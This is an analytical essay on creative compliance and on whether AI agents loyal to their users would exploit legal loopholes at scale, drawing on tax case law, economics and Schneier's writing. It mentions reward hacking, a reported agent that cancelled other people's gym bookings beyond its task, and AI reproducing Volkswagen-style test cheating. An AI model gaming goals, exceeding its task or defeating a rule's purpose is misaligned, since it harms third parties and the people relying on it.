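# Creative Compliance and Loophole Exploitation by AI Agents Loyal to Their Users

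## Obeying the letter of the law while defeating its purpose

Creative compliance means meeting the literal terms of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In the 1980s, for example, Britain charged a development land tax on any sale of land whose development value came to more than £50,000. The property company Bowater wanted to sell a plot to another firm, Milton Pipes, for more than £250,000. It first sold five shares in the plot, at £36,000 each, to five sister companies in its own group, which then owned the land jointly. Each company sold its share to Milton Pipes for £52,000, making a profit of £16,000, well below the threshold. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance* (Prebble and Prebble, 2010) recounts that the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted all these sales as genuine in 1988, so Bowater escaped the tax.

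A scheme of that kind used to require a good lawyer and a client who could pay for one. *Can we rely on law*, a July 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will speed up the discovery and spread of loopholes and make them available to everyone. A loophole here is a gap between a rule's words and its aim that someone can use without plainly breaking the rule. If every person and firm has an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision, looking for loopholes on their behalf, it is unclear whether government by rules can keep working as it does now.

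Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law at Oxford, studied creative compliance for some 25 years, largely by interviewing lawyers, accountants, bankers and regulators. *When compliance is not the solution but the problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes four responses to a tax bill. People may pay willingly, pay and complain, or not pay and carry their cash abroad in a suitcase. Those with the resources can also have lawyers change the legal form of what they do, so that they can claim it falls outside a costly rule or inside a favourable one. This fourth response is creative compliance, which follows the letter of the law but undermines the policy behind it.

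Creative compliance is attractive because the person doing it can always present it as "not illegal". McBarnet insists that this is only a claim. Nobody can say whether a scheme is lawful until a court has ruled on it, and many schemes succeed because no one contests them. Even a taxpayer who loses in court has some protection from the penalties and stigma of fraud, because they have misapplied the law rather than ignored it.

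McBarnet argues that creative compliance arises partly from the law itself, because drafters compromise, make mistakes and cannot foresee every case. It also requires someone who reads the statute for ways around it. Such a reader looks for omissions, for exemptions that an activity could be rearranged to fit, and for definitions so exact that a small change puts the activity outside them. British employers, for example, owed national insurance contributions on pay, but not on pay in the form of shares. Financial firms therefore gave large bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. When the government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which the new rule did not cover.

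Company accounts provide an example outside tax. A British statute of 1985 required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. Company B counted as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. To avoid this rule, A and its bank each took half of B's shares and appointed half of its directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A therefore had effective control of B, but B did not legally count as a subsidiary, so investors reading A's accounts saw none of B's debts.

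### Evasion, avoidance and intended reliefs

Tax lawyers distinguish three kinds of conduct. Evasion breaks the law, usually by concealment or false statements, as when a shop understates its cash takings. Avoidance reduces the tax owed through arrangements that the taxpayer claims are lawful. Mitigation, as many lawyers call it, is the use of a relief that the legislature intended, such as a deduction for a gift to charity. Taxpayers may choose the cheaper of two lawful ways to arrange their money, so the line between mitigation and avoidance matters a great deal.

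The line between non-compliance and creative compliance is not always clear. A group of Australian barristers owed millions of dollars in tax and did not pay, which is ordinary non-compliance. But they then went bankrupt, with the tax office as the creditor. This creative use of bankruptcy law shielded them from the sanctions of tax law, while critics suspected that their families kept the assets.

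The boundary between avoidance and an ordinary business choice is also unclear. When the British government proposed value added tax on heating fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax on it, and sold the residence hot water, which was untaxed. McBarnet counts this as creative compliance, with good reason. Yet a residence that had always bought hot water from an outside supplier would have had the same tax result, and nobody would have called it avoidance.

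Even a tax relief that lawmakers intended can be used for avoidance. New Zealand allowed a group of companies to pool its members' profits and losses and pay tax on the net figure, to make the system fairer. In a 1986 case, the judges nevertheless treated one group, Challenge Corporation, as having taken advantage of this relief. The British judge Lord Denning once proposed that an arrangement is avoidance if one can tell that its makers set it up that way to avoid tax. Prebble and Prebble object that this amounts to saying that avoidance is whatever looks like avoidance, and they note that some people deny any meaningful line between avoidance and mitigation.

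### Picciotto's objection

Saying that someone has kept to the letter of a rule but defeated its purpose assumes that everyone involved knows what the rule requires. In *Constructing Compliance* (2005), the legal scholar Sol Picciotto denies that they usually do. He agrees with Lon Fuller that applying a rule to any case, even an easy one, requires a judgement about what the rule is for. Fuller was criticising the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view, which many lawyers share, that a rule has a settled core of meaning and a doubtful fringe. If Fuller is right, people who disagree about a rule's purpose will also disagree about its core, and each side may sincerely think the other has misread it. When Picciotto asked colleagues which expenses an employee may deduct from taxable pay, even tax researchers gave markedly different answers.

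The Vestey family, British meat importers, are Picciotto's main illustration. Their American rival, the Chicago Beef Trust, paid almost no British tax on its large British sales because it was based abroad and sold through independent importers. In 1915 the Vesteys moved their headquarters to Argentina. Sir William Vestey told a royal commission that he would rather live in Britain and wanted only "equality of taxation with the foreigner". When the government did not promise this, the brothers came home and routed their rents through a trust in Paris. The Vesteys thought they were correcting an unfair tax, but the tax authorities saw avoidance and fought the family through the courts for decades, mostly losing.

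This is a serious problem for McBarnet's definition where the basic concept is in dispute, as when a firm slaughters cattle in one country and sells the meat in fifty. It matters less in the fine wine case, because no one at those firms can have believed that a charge on pay was meant to exempt pay in wine. People who take a step that has no use except to get outside a rule have usually understood the rule well enough. Picciotto does not reject appeals to purpose either. *Constructing Compliance* (Picciotto, 2007), the journal version of the argument, favours tax law built on general principles that state their purpose, combined with detailed rules.

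### Rules, standards and harm to others

That proposal mixes two ways of writing law. A rule, such as "drive no faster than 50 km/h", fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves the content for someone to judge afterwards. American export controls on AI chips use a rule when they cover chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. The Biological Weapons Convention uses a standard in banning biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A chip designer can stay under the threshold by aiming for 4,799. It is much harder to aim just short of "no justification", but an honest laboratory also has more trouble knowing whether it complies. The law review article *Good Faith and Law Evasion* criticizes both approaches, arguing that constantly rewriting narrow rules is costly and can leave the law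 lagging behind, while broad standards inevitably catch conduct that nobody wanted to stop.

The choice matters most where a rule protects people who have no say in the conduct it governs. An external harm, which economists call a negative externality, is a harm to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the usual example. Corrective rules are the taxes, limits, permits and liability rules meant to make people take account of such harm.

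In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Avital Balwit brought this idea to AI by separating two meanings of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. It has social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects. A program that maximises the time people spend on a social network can be perfectly aligned in the direct sense even if it polarises their politics in doing so.

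Much current thinking about AI assistants favours loyalty to the operator. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that continuously align to their users' preferences and negotiate for them. The usual safeguard is the law. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within legal bounds, and should rigorously obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

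Together, these ideas suggest a division of labour in which the law deals with external harm and a purely loyal agent pursues its user's interests within the law, giving no separate weight to effects on others. Korinek and Balwit's analysis contains a good argument for leaving external harm to the law, although they do not draw that conclusion. Members of a society disagree about what they want, and no voting method short of dictatorship reliably turns their preferences into one complete and consistent ranking. An assistant that set out to serve society would have to decide whose preferences count, and if it guessed wrong, it would be imposing its own view on everybody else. It may therefore be better to leave the weighing of interests to legislatures and let assistants work for their users.

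Creative compliance threatens this arrangement even if no agent ever breaks a law. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. A purely loyal agent takes account of harm to others only where a corrective rule forbids the harm or puts a price on it, and the rule can do this only through its words.
2. Where the words and the purpose come apart, the agent can keep the user's profit and leave the harm in place while shedding the cost. It gives the harm no weight of its own, so it has no reason to hold back.
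3. Once everyone has such an agent, use of the gap becomes general, and the harm that the legislature set out to prevent comes back.

Suppose a factory's smoke does £100 of damage to its neighbours, and filters would cost £60. A £100 tax on the smoke makes filters the cheaper choice. But if a lawful rearrangement costing £10 takes the smoke outside the tax's definition, a loyal agent will recommend it. The factory saves £50 compared with installing filters, and the neighbours bear £100 of damage. The total cost is £110, compared with £60 for filters. The tax protects the neighbours only as long as the workaround's friction, meaning its combined cost in fees, effort, legal risk and reluctance, exceeds £60.

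Banks did something similar with the international rules agreed in Basel in 1988, which made them hold capital in proportion to their risks as a cushion against losses. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, traced how banks and their lawyers moved loans into separate companies designed to keep the loans off the banks' books. Banks could then lend more without holding more capital, and the chance to package and sell loans encouraged them to make risky ones, including subprime mortgages. In interviews from before the financial crisis, bank lawyers spoke of regulation as an obstacle to get round. The interviews are strong evidence of intent, but they do not establish how much of the crisis circumvention caused, and McBarnet accepts that the regulations themselves may have been too weak. Still, most of the people who paid for the crisis had no part in designing those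 structures, and an agent under orders to stay within the law could have helped to design many of them.

There are four broad views on loyal agents that exploit loopholes. The first is that they would weaken rule-based law, which has always depended on most people not looking for the gaps. The second is that law can cope with them through broad standards and court doctrines that cancel the benefit of artificial schemes. The third is that users are entitled to every lawful gap, much as clients are entitled to a lawyer who looks for one, and that closing gaps is the legislature's job. The fourth is that an agent should respect a law's purpose even where the wording would allow what its user wants. The disagreement is partly moral, about what an agent owes to people other than its user and who gets to decide what a law is for. It is also factual: whether AI models can find loopholes that hold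 up, whether the price of advice was what kept most people from using them, how badly avoidance damages corrective rules in particular, and whether lawmakers can close gaps as fast as agents find them.

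## The view that loyal agents would wear down rule-based law

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist who lectures at Harvard's Kennedy School, has warned since 2021 that AI will find and exploit loopholes faster than governments can cope with. In computer security, a hack is a way of using a system that its designers did not intend. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) applied the word to any system of rules. A hack in this sense follows the rules but subverts their intent, at the expense of some other part of the system. *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (Schneier, 2026) gave a shorter definition: "Something that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers." This definition covers creative compliance, but it also covers the curved hockey stick, which made shots faster and the game more dangerous at a time when the rulebook did not mention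 blade shape.

Schneier compares a tax code to a computer program that takes in a person's finances and outputs the tax they owe. Both kinds of code contain mistakes, and he calls a mistake a vulnerability if someone can exploit it, as with a tax loophole. A 2017 US tax law contained a typing error that classed military death benefits as earned income, so bereaved families received unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier considers this a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less.

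Some loopholes arise from the way several rules interact. American technology companies used the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax, exploiting a gap created by the combination of several countries' tax laws. Such gaps are hard for a person to search for because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and a set of 1,000 contains 499,500. Schneier estimates that American tax law runs to about 70,000 pages, including regulations and rulings.

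Schneier argues that human limits have kept the search for loopholes in check. Finding a new hack takes expertise, time, creativity and luck. People also worry about their reputations and about punishment, and even the most selfish have contradictory impulses. Companies have fewer scruples, but people still make their decisions. An AI system has none of these limits, and it can do in hours what takes a team of lawyers months. He concluded that no existing system of government could deal with hundreds of newly discovered tax loopholes, let alone thousands.

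In 2021 Schneier thought that the vagueness of law would hold AI back for some time. A program could then search a system for loopholes only if somebody had turned its rules into a form a computer could process, which is easy for the board game Go and hard for a statute full of words like "reasonable". He expected tax lawyers to stay fully employed and the first AI-made hacks to appear in finance, where many rules are close to formulas. Language models have since weakened that protection, because they work directly on the text of a statute. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) points to German researchers who used such models to find gaps in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded. The researchers warn that cheap legal reasoning could endanger today's legal systems, although they accept that courts deal with most exploits through interpretation.

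Vagueness may even help the agents. The 2021 essay also argues that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they are open to more readings. This seems to conflict with the hope that vagueness protects the law, but both claims can be true if vagueness protected the law only because software interpreted it poorly. An AI that interprets vague language well would remove that protection and could exploit the extra readings.

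Schneier has mostly expected these tools to serve the powerful. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) is confident that major investment banks are already secretly feeding tax codes to AI. Lawyers and accountants would then discard the ideas that do not work and sell the rest to wealthy clients. He gives no evidence, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. In this scenario, people who already have good advisers get more loopholes. Personal agents could also bring existing loopholes to people who have never had an adviser. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, compare AI agents to genies that grant a wish exactly as worded, and observe that these genies are now "in everyone's hands".

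### Loopholes that nobody asked for

A person may tell an AI to search the world's tax codes for profitable gaps, or an AI may exploit a gap without being asked while doing another job. Schneier thinks both are dangerous, but he worries more about the second, because "we might never know it happened".

Schneier's explanation is reward hacking, in which an AI achieves a goal in a way its designers neither wanted nor intended. One programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he trained an AI by rewarding it for not hitting the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because the back had no sensors. He argues that any goal put into words leaves something out. Someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to be told not to snatch a cup from a stranger, but a machine may lack that background knowledge.

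Schneier's example from the law is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's engineers programmed its cars to detect official emissions tests and run the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Schneier suggests that an AI told to maximise performance while passing the test could produce the same design, and that its programmers might never notice. But Volkswagen broke the law, so this was evasion. An agent that reliably obeyed the law would have to reject the design.

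Schneier and Raghavan describe a more everyday case, a gym booking. In August 2026, the technology news site *The Register* reported that an AI agent had got its user into a full class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user had asked it only to book a class.

Schneier attributes such behaviour to a lack of context: the machine does not know that it is cheating. This explanation fits the vacuum cleaner well but current language models less well, since they can usually explain what a statute is for. The case against purely loyal agents does not depend on it, because such an agent may understand a rule's purpose and still disregard it.

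Ordinary instructions also make it hard to tell what a user has asked for. Someone who tells an agent to "do my taxes and don't let me overpay" has neither requested a loophole nor ruled one out. If the agent finds one and fills in the forms accordingly, the user may never decide whether to use it.

### Why most people leave loopholes alone

Additional loopholes matter only if people use them, and people leave many known loopholes unused. Legal scholars have studied the reasons in work on regulatory arbitrage. In *Regulatory Arbitrage*, Victor Fleischer (2010) argues that, as many people suspect, rich, well-advised and politically connected people avoid regulatory burdens that everyone else bears. They restructure a deal to exploit a gap between its economics and its legal treatment, while changing the economics as little as possible.

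In *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, Pollman (2019) retells Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed if incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. Fleischer considers this rational as long as the regulatory saving exceeds the added transaction costs. Pollman also describes how Pandora, an internet radio company, bought an ordinary radio station to present itself as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. Few small companies could buy a radio station for that purpose, even if they knew about the loophole.

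Pollman observes that gaps and differences between laws are plentiful, and asks why companies do not exploit more of them. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of her paper, she credits Fleischer with identifying legal, transactional, professional, ethical and political constraints. An AI agent would reduce some of these frictions more than others.

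**Transaction costs**, the expense of arranging a deal, would probably fall the most. An agent can read the statute, complete the forms, draft the contracts and look for someone to take the other side. It cannot remove costs that are part of the deal. The company in Bermuda would still have less suitable corporate law even if its agent filed the papers cheaply. Pollman adds that laws come bundled with other things a company needs, such as investors and skilled staff, so a company may have to give up a lot to escape one rule.

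Some lawyers and accountants refuse to sign off on aggressive schemes because they could lose their licences and reputations. An agent has no licence to lose, so when a household files its own tax return with an agent's help, this professional check disappears unless the agent's developer builds in a substitute. The check remains where the law or a cautious business partner requires a signed opinion from a qualified person.

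Ethical constraints would also weaken, though perhaps not vanish. A purely loyal agent is not itself reluctant to harm others. The user may be, but that reluctance has an effect only if the agent explains the scheme and asks whether to proceed. A user who sees only a smaller tax bill won't know about the harm.

Legal constraints include penalties and anti-avoidance rules, which cancel the benefit of arrangements made mainly to escape a law's purpose. An agent can look for schemes that these constraints do not cover, and it can keep better records than most taxpayers do, but a court can still strike the scheme down. How much agents weaken these constraints therefore depends heavily on the courts.

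**Political constraints** could be weaker or stronger for households than for companies. Pollman argues that a company can lose its "social license", the public approval that lets it operate smoothly, if it engages in aggressive arbitrage. A household has no brand to protect and attracts no headlines. When millions of households use the same loophole, though, the lost revenue appears in the national budget and gives the legislature a strong reason to act. But those households are also voters, and they may resent losing a benefit they have come to rely on.

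Lower frictions would weaken new laws as well as old ones. In *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning*, the tax scholar David Schizer studied narrow reforms aimed at particular tax schemes. Some stop the scheme, while others lead taxpayers to adjust the deal just enough to escape the new wording. Schizer finds that the outcome often depends on frictions outside tax law, such as transaction costs and the effect on a company's published accounts. A reform that works today because the next workaround costs too much may therefore fail once an agent lowers that cost.

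### A household's decision

Suppose that a loophole would save a household $800 in tax. The paperwork and the risk of trouble with the tax authority are worth $100 to the household, and an adviser would charge $2,000 to arrange everything. The household will use the loophole only if

saving > fee + hassle and risk.

With an adviser, the right-hand side comes to $2,100, so the household pays its tax in full. If an AI agent does the same work for $5, the right-hand side falls to $105 and the household comes out $695 ahead. If 10 million households are in this position, the government's loss rises from nothing to $8 billion. Neither the statute nor the taxpayers' honesty has changed, so the rule had been raising that money only because advice was expensive.

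The same calculation explains why the rich have used loopholes all along. A taxpayer who stood to save $50,000 would have paid the $2,000 fee. Using an agent instead of an adviser lowers the saving above which the loophole is worth using from $2,100 to $105. To undo the change through enforcement alone, the government would have to raise the hassle and risk of the $800 loophole from $100 to about $795.

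This calculation leaves out the cost of finding the loophole, but that cost matters little once many people use it. If the search costs $1 million, it comes to 10 cents each when shared among 10 million households. Other agents can then copy the method and recommend it to their users if the discoverer publishes it, sells it cheaply or fails to keep it secret.

A loophole also saves each household the same amount, even if millions of others use it. When gold is cheaper in Zurich than in London, traders buy in one city and sell in the other until the prices meet and the profit disappears. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage does not remove the difference in regulatory cost in this way.

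Cheap legal help on a large scale has at least one precedent. Schneier cites DoNotPay, a free automated service that by 2021 had helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in cities such as London and New York. DoNotPay shows that many people will use a legal procedure once somebody removes the cost and effort. It is weaker evidence about loopholes, since cities offer appeals so that motorists can contest bad tickets.

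### Good advice for each user and a bad result for all

The 10 million households do not simply gain $8 billion, because the government still has to pay for schools and roads. Suppose that it recovers the lost money through an equal charge on the same households. If they all use the loophole, the charge comes to $800 each. The outcome for any one household then depends on what the others do:

| | The others pay in full | The others use the loophole |
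|---|---|---|
| This household pays in full | $0 | −$800 |
| This household uses the loophole | +$695 | −$105 |

In both columns the household is $695 better off using the loophole, because its own effect on the charge is less than a hundredth of a cent. A loyal agent will therefore always recommend it. But if every household follows this advice, each ends up $105 worse off than if they had all paid in full. Together they bear $1.05 billion in fees, hassle and risk, and the government collects the same revenue as before.

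This is a collective action problem, in which each person does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off when all do it. No agent has made a mistake, and one scrupulous agent cannot fix the problem, because its restraint would cost its user $695 and restore $800 out of $8 billion. A user could, without contradiction, exploit the loophole and vote for a party that promised to close it.

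Loopholes in rules that protect people from harm can cause losses that are harder to recover than tax revenue. A government can replace missing revenue with another tax, but a family living next to a factory cannot undo the pollution it breathed while the factory was using a loophole.

Law is the usual solution to such problems. If each fishing boat gains by catching more but the stock collapses when they all do, a quota can make every crew better off. Loophole use is harder to stop this way because the remedy is another rule, and the same agents will look for loopholes in that one too. On the day a government publishes the new rule, capable agents could start searching for the next equivalent of bonuses paid in fine wine, and they could do so in every household rather than in a few banks.

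In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces how economics and technology moved a calculating attitude from the edges of legal compliance to its centre, and argues that this systematically undermines society's ability to manage risks together. Most households have never worked out what they gain or lose by obeying each rule that applies to them, but an agent could routinely do it for them. It is hard to predict whether people would feel less bound by the rules in the longer term, but if they did, a tax system that relies on willing payment could lose a lot of revenue.

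Murray also cautions against the fatalist belief that all regulation is futile, which Schneier does not hold. In his 2021 essay, Schneier expected defenders to win in the end, because a legislator, a journalist or a watchdog group could use the same AI to search a bill for loopholes before it became law. He saw the danger mainly in the transition, when agents can search a vast body of old law that nobody has tested this way.

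### What the argument assumes

The table's results follow from its numbers, but those numbers depend on claims that need evidence. One is that AI can find loopholes that work. Schneier himself expects AI to produce many tricks that fail, and he relies on lawyers and accountants to weed them out. If a $5 agent cannot do the same, its users face a much greater risk than the $100 assumed here.

The argument also assumes that the price of advice was what held people back. If the household's hassle, risk and reluctance were really worth $900, even an agent that charged nothing would make no difference. Finally, the argument assumes that courts will let most of the schemes stand and that lawmakers will close gaps more slowly than agents find them.

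Some versions of the view depend on these claims more than others do. The prediction of mass use by ordinary households fails if any of the four is badly wrong. Schneier's example of banks requires only that AI finds more workable schemes than human advisers do, and that courts and legislatures do not catch up. The price of advice hardly matters in this case, because the banks' clients can already pay for it and the banks' lawyers can check what the AI finds.

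## The view that courts and broad standards can absorb clever compliance

A tax scheme can follow every word of a statute and still fail in court. Judges in the United States, Britain and many other countries can look past the form of an arrangement and apply the tax to what the taxpayer actually did. Where they will do so, gaps in the statute's wording give the user no lawful benefit, however many an agent finds, and an agent that obeys the law should not recommend using them.

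### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation. United Mortgage held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities, which Gregory wanted to sell for her own profit. If United Mortgage had simply handed her the shares, they would have counted as a dividend and she would have owed much more tax. She took a longer route:

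1. On 18 September she set up a new company called Averill.
2. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and received the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

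The statute did not tax shareholders on shares they received under "a plan of reorganization". It defined a reorganization to include a company's transfer of some of its assets to a second company, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had made such a transfer to Averill, which Gregory controlled. Her lawyers argued that this was therefore a reorganization, whatever her motive. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, agreed.

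The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935. Justice George Sutherland, who wrote the opinion, accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and he set her motive aside. He asked whether she had done what the statute intended. He reasoned that a reorganization meant reorganizing a company's business, and Averill never had any business. It existed for six days in order to transfer shares to Gregory.

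Judges still disagree about how broadly this reasoning applies. On a narrow reading, Sutherland only interpreted the word "reorganization". But he also wrote that the scheme followed the terms of the statutory definition, which suggests that a court may deny a benefit even to someone who has met the statute's terms.

### The Ramsay cases in Britain

British judges used to examine each step of a tax scheme separately, so a scheme usually worked if each step was genuine. The House of Lords changed this approach in 1981 in *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners*. Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of about £188,000 and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It acquired another company, made it two equal loans and then shifted the interest from one loan to the other. The loan with the higher interest rose in value, while the shares in the borrowing company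 fell by about as much. Ramsay claimed the gain on the loan was exempt from tax and the loss on the shares was deductible. The judges looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss.

In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), the House of Lords applied this approach to a scheme that did not cancel itself out. A family that wanted to sell its companies first exchanged its shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then sold the family's shares to the buyer. The exchange would have postponed the tax, but the judges ignored it because it was part of a single plan and had no purpose except to save tax.

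Four years later the House of Lords limited the doctrine to plans whose final step is practically certain when the first one takes place. Bowater escaped development land tax because its sale to Milton Pipes was not certain when it divided the land among its sister companies.

British courts now treat *Ramsay* as a way of reading statutes. They ask what a provision is for and whether it covers the facts, viewed realistically. In 2016 the Supreme Court used this approach against a scheme in which the bank UBS paid bonuses in shares that staff would lose if a stock market index rose above a set level within a few weeks. Shares with such restrictions qualified for a tax relief. The court held that the condition had no business purpose and disregarded it, so the bankers owed income tax on the shares.

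The approach is weaker where a statute works like a formula, because the court has no broad concept such as "reorganization" to interpret. Prebble and Prebble cite *Mayes*, where Lord Justice Toulson reluctantly let a tax scheme stand. He thought the result "instinctively seems wrong" because it bore no relation to commercial reality and gave the taxpayer a windfall Parliament could not have intended.

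### The American economic substance test

In 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine that had grown out of *Gregory* into section 7701(o) of the tax code. As Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) sets out, the test has two limbs. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if

- it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, leaving federal income tax aside, and
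- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it other than saving federal income tax.

A transaction must pass both limbs, or the taxpayer loses the tax benefit. The taxpayer also owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts with the return. The penalty applies even if the taxpayer acted in good faith and had a reasonable excuse, so a household that relied on its agent's advice would still have to pay it.

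The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) is a recent test of the doctrine. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, found a mismatch in a 2017 tax law. An American company owed tax on certain profits of a foreign subsidiary only if it owned the subsidiary on the last day of the tax year. But when it sold a subsidiary, it could treat its gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings, and deduct that dividend.

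Liberty Global used three internal steps to create $4.8 billion in paper earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. In a fourth step, an affiliate sold its interest in the subsidiary to Liberty Global's British parent before the year ended. Liberty Global then claimed that it owed no tax on those earnings and that they made its $2.4 billion gain on the sale a deductible dividend. The plan went through sixteen versions, and the company carried it out over four days in December 2018.

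On appeal, the government did not dispute that the scheme complied mechanically with the tax code. Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps failed both parts of the test, but it argued that the doctrine was not relevant and could not override the code's literal terms. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by two votes to one and upheld the denial of the deduction. The government won under this broad standard after failing to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, which a lower court had struck down because the Treasury had skipped public consultation.

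The judges disagreed about when the doctrine is relevant. The majority applied it to attempts to use the code mechanically for a benefit that Congress did not intend. In her dissent, Judge Allison Eid objected that this gives the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. She would apply the doctrine only where the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive, as provisions that use words such as "loss" and "indebtedness" do. She pointed out that the code often lets taxpayers choose a legal form purely for its tax result, as when a business chooses its tax classification. A test that struck down every choice without a business purpose would take away benefits that Congress deliberately granted.

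Eid's objection is serious, and other courts have not settled it. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), a couple had deducted payments to purported insurance companies. The US Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two limbs, but the couple still lost and owed the 40% penalty. The law firm Davis Polk considers the *Liberty Global* ruling in tension with *Patel* and finds no meaningful guidance in it. In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global* before all its active judges, though three of the twelve voted for a rehearing.

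### A scheme for an ordinary household

Suppose a household has made $4,000 on its investments and owes 20% tax on the gain, or $800. For $5, its AI agent offers a small version of the *Ramsay* scheme. The household would set up a company, lend it money and rearrange the loans so that one asset gains $4,000 and another loses the same amount. The agent has found wording that seems to exempt the gain and allow the loss.

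The scheme fails the first limb because the household is no richer or poorer afterwards, apart from the tax and the $5. It also fails the second, because the household has no reason besides the tax saving to make the loans, and the agent's records would probably show this. The doctrine is relevant because the deduction depends on a "loss". A court could therefore apply it even on Eid's narrower reading.

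Lord Templeman's test in the *Challenge Corporation* case leads to the same answer. As Prebble and Prebble explain, he distinguished people who bear the loss or expense that earns a tax reduction from people who claim the reduction without bearing it. A donor who deducts a gift to charity has less money, whereas the household would deduct a loss it had not suffered.

Enforcement is a separate matter. If the tax authority discovers the scheme, the household must pay the $800 it owed anyway and, without disclosure, a penalty of $320. Leaving out interest and hassle, and writing *p* for the chance of discovery, its expected gain is

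$795 − *p* × $1,120.

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 71%. A household that cared only about money might well use a scheme certain to fail in court, because the tax authority cannot examine most returns closely enough to find it.

A law-abiding agent would not make that bet. If it treats court doctrine as part of the law, it must reject the deduction even when nobody is likely to check, just as it must refuse to hide income. Such agents could make anti-avoidance rules more effective than they are today, when some advisers sell schemes that depend on escaping notice. This is a strong reply to the fear that agents will weaken the law, but it depends on developers building agents that apply doctrines as well as statutes. The reply is weaker in doubtful cases, where the agent has to decide how likely a scheme must be to succeed before recommending it.

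Congress also left a gap for households. For individuals, the two-limb test covers only transactions connected with a business or an activity for producing income, which includes investing but not purely personal arrangements.

### Britain's general anti-abuse rule

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority disregard an arrangement even if no specific provision forbids it. Prebble and Prebble trace what appears to be the first one to a New Zealand statute of 1879. Many also let the authority tax the transaction that would have reflected economic reality. Germany's version applies when a taxpayer chooses an "inappropriate" legal option that produces a tax advantage legislators did not intend, unless the taxpayer can show good reasons unrelated to tax.

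Britain had no rule of this kind until Parliament enacted the general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. The rule covers an arrangement only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes. Much ordinary tax planning meets that condition, so the second mostly determines which arrangements the rule covers. It is met when the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions involved.

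Under what lawyers call the double reasonableness test, a scheme survives if a sensible person could think it reasonable, even if the judge does not. The judge considers whether the result fits the policy behind the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority must prove its case, and must first seek the opinion of an independent advisory panel. Taxpayers who lose can face a penalty of 60% of the tax at stake.

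Bowater's five sales would very likely fail this test. They were contrived steps with no apparent use except to keep each profit under a threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone could call them a reasonable way to sell one plot of land. But by design, the test does not cover schemes on which sensible people disagree. An agent that knows the test well could concentrate on those schemes and draft the most persuasive defence of each one in advance.

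### When a standard costs less than a rule

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, set out the usual economic analysis of the choice between rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to enact than a standard because someone has to investigate and decide its content in advance, but advisers and courts have to work out a standard's content each time they apply it. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper for conduct that occurs often, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

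Made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. With *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if

$1,000,000 + $100*n* < $100,000 + $10,000*n*,

which is true from the 91st case onwards.

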